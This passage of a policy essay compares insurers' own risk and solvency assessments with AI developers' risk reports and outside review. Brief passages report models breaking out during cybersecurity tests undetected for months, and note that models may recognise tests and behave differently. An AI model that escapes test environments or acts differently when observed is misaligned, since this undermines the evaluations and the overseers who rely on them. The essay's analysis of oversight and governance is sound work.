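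The break-ins during cybersecurity tests this summer show how the system worked in practice. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It then moved quickly, raising its misalignment rating on 14 August and citing the incidents, although its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that it was still analysing them at the end of that month.

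The company reassessed promptly once it knew of the problem, but it found out late, after a competitor's disclosure. An insurer that takes three months to discover a loss has a weakness, even if it reassesses within weeks of the discovery.

The 10 November declaration that Anthropic had met its research threshold is another significant change. The next regular report is due by mid-February 2027, and an outsider can check whether the company publishes a new analysis before then.

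### 7. Did an informed outsider read it?

METR read the August report's parts on misalignment and automated research, with much better access to data for the second. In its review of the February report, METR had objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, and had recommended evidence that would give earlier warning. Perhaps partly in response, the private August report included a leading indicator, the one that implied an acceleration of 1.97.

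Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has had access similar to an employee's since October, and that Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess.

An outsider should ask who chose the reviewer and who controlled the text. For the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, METR wrote the first draft and approved the final version, but Anthropic could edit the text in between. Under the policy, reviewers in a full external review may publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information, and they must comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. These terms give them independence closer to that of an insurance supervisor.

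The company can also refuse an outside reviewer, whereas an insurer must send its ORSA to its supervisor. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Insurers have records of past losses, while AI developers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Even insurers use judgement when the data run out, though. The river insurer cannot establish its correlation from data, and every ORSA must include risks that nobody can quantify, such as a mistaken strategy. But an insurer can learn something about large floods from small ones, and measuring a river does not change how it behaves, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling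 out its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Insurers can also measure different risks in the same unit. The river insurer can express a flood and a fall in office prices as amounts of capital, combine them and compare the total with its own funds. A developer that rates three risks "low" can't add them up without saying what "low" means. If the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe each year is about 3% if "low" means 1%, but about 0.03% if it means 0.01%. The developer could attach a range of probabilities to each rating. The ranges would be wide and open to dispute, but so is the river insurer's estimate, and directors could at least see how much risk they were accepting.

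The lack of a binding minimum is a bigger problem. An insurer's own view can be candid partly because it sets no capital requirement, and the SCR still protects customers if the firm ignores its own estimate. The EU and Californian rules enforce procedures and the developer's own framework, but they do not set a level of safety that every model must reach. The developer's own thresholds therefore have to serve as both its candid view of risk and the minimum standard.

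Evidence from banks suggests that firms skew their estimates when those estimates bind them, so making a developer's own thresholds stricter could make its assessments less honest. This puts critics of the developers in a difficult position. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complains that the February rewrite broke promises people had relied on, and that its fundamental design principle is flexibility. In his comments on the August report, he expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he is probably right. It would be better to set a floor that does not depend on the developer's estimate, such as a security standard for the weights of every model above a certain size. The floor would fit some developers badly, as the standard formula fits some insurers badly, but it would leave developers freer to be frank in the rest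 of their assessments.

An ORSA also concerns the insurer's own survival, whereas an AI developer's worst risks fall mainly on other people. If a developer worth $500 billion causes a $5 trillion catastrophe, its owners can lose at most a tenth of that. Insurance rules have begun to address harm to others. From 2027, some insurers will have to examine how their activities could endanger the financial system. But violations at American insurers rose after the ORSA became law, which suggests that a developer that assessed only the dangers to itself might also become safer at the public's expense.

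Finally, capital pays for a loss after it has happened, and no amount of it can reverse a pandemic, so AI developers need to rely on prevention. Much of the comparison with insurers still holds, because an ORSA covers capital "or other means". The river insurer, for example, dealt with its dependence on one broker by finding other brokers. But insurers and developers differ in how they can handle uncertainty. An insurer that is unsure of its flood risk can hold more capital in case its estimate is wrong, whereas a developer has to leave a safety margin by adding safeguards early or delaying a model.

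Anthropic once tried to express such a distance as a number. Its first policy used a buffer, so that its tests would give warning before a model six times larger in scale became dangerous. In 2024 the company disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. A fixed buffer also lasts for less time when progress speeds up. If effective computing power grows 9 times in a year, a sixfold buffer lasts

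ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or about ten months.

At twice that rate of progress, the same buffer lasts about five months. It could run out between two Risk Reports.

### Confidential filing or publication

American insurers file their ORSA reports confidentially, which presumably makes them more willing to include bad news. Anthropic makes a related argument for giving outside evaluators private access. Some of its information could help malicious people or competitors, so it lets a few experts see more than it could publish and asks them to report their conclusions.

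The August report offers evidence for both sides. Publication did not stop Anthropic from disclosing an embarrassing failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in the company's classifiers affected 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded its own February safety verdict. But on acceleration, the private version expressed less confidence than the public one that the company remained below its threshold. Companies may find it easier to publish a fault they have fixed than a doubt about whether they should change what they are doing now.

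The public also has a stronger claim to see AI developers' assessments than insurers', because policyholders are protected by a supervisor and a capital requirement, and people exposed to AI risks mostly have neither. But publishing the assessments in full could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and a developer might stop recording its internal doubts if it had to publish them all.

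A developer can give a qualified reader the full version of its assessment and publish a shorter one, but the value of that reader's review depends on how much the reader may disclose. METR could write that the four companies in its pilot had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence. It added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers cannot use the table to check the conclusion.

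Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. A permanent supervisor with a legal right to see such documents would be better than an occasional subpoena, because it could compare assessments from year to year. The public version should still give the central estimate, the range around it and its distance from the threshold. Publishing these figures would not help a competitor build a better model, and a developer that left them out would have to explain why.

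### Proposals to borrow from financial regulation

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett adapts a model common in banks and insurers for AI developers. The staff who build and run AI systems manage the risks day to day. Separate risk and compliance teams advise them and check their work. Internal auditors examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than to the executives. In a later paper, Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced AI need an internal audit function, though he accepts that this might not be enough.

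Anthropic has parts of such a system. It has a Responsible Scaling Officer and lets employees report breaches anonymously. It also promises to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover whether Anthropic's judgements about risk were right.

For eleven months, the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations. An internal auditor who sent a few forbidden requests through each route to the model might have found the gap in a day. The auditor would need little knowledge of how to build a model, and the check does not depend on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

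The main objection is that banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 crisis and failed anyway. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and risk and compliance staff lacked status to challenge the people who earned the money. The same could happen at an AI company, where few auditors would understand the research as well as the researchers do. Power's complaint about risk management also applies, because auditors favour controls that leave a record and may miss a danger nobody has listed.

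Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller AI accidents, to reflect the uninsurable catastrophe that the developer risked, and that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. This would give owners a reason to care about harm to others that exceeds the company's value. But the proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on courts being able to estimate how much worse it could have been.

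The easiest practices for AI developers to copy are those they can adopt on their own, such as internal audit, board challenge and regular reports. The EU introduced these practices for insurers together with a capital requirement and a supervisor who can withdraw a firm's authorisation. An AI company that copied only the ORSA would still decide for itself how to respond to unfavourable findings.
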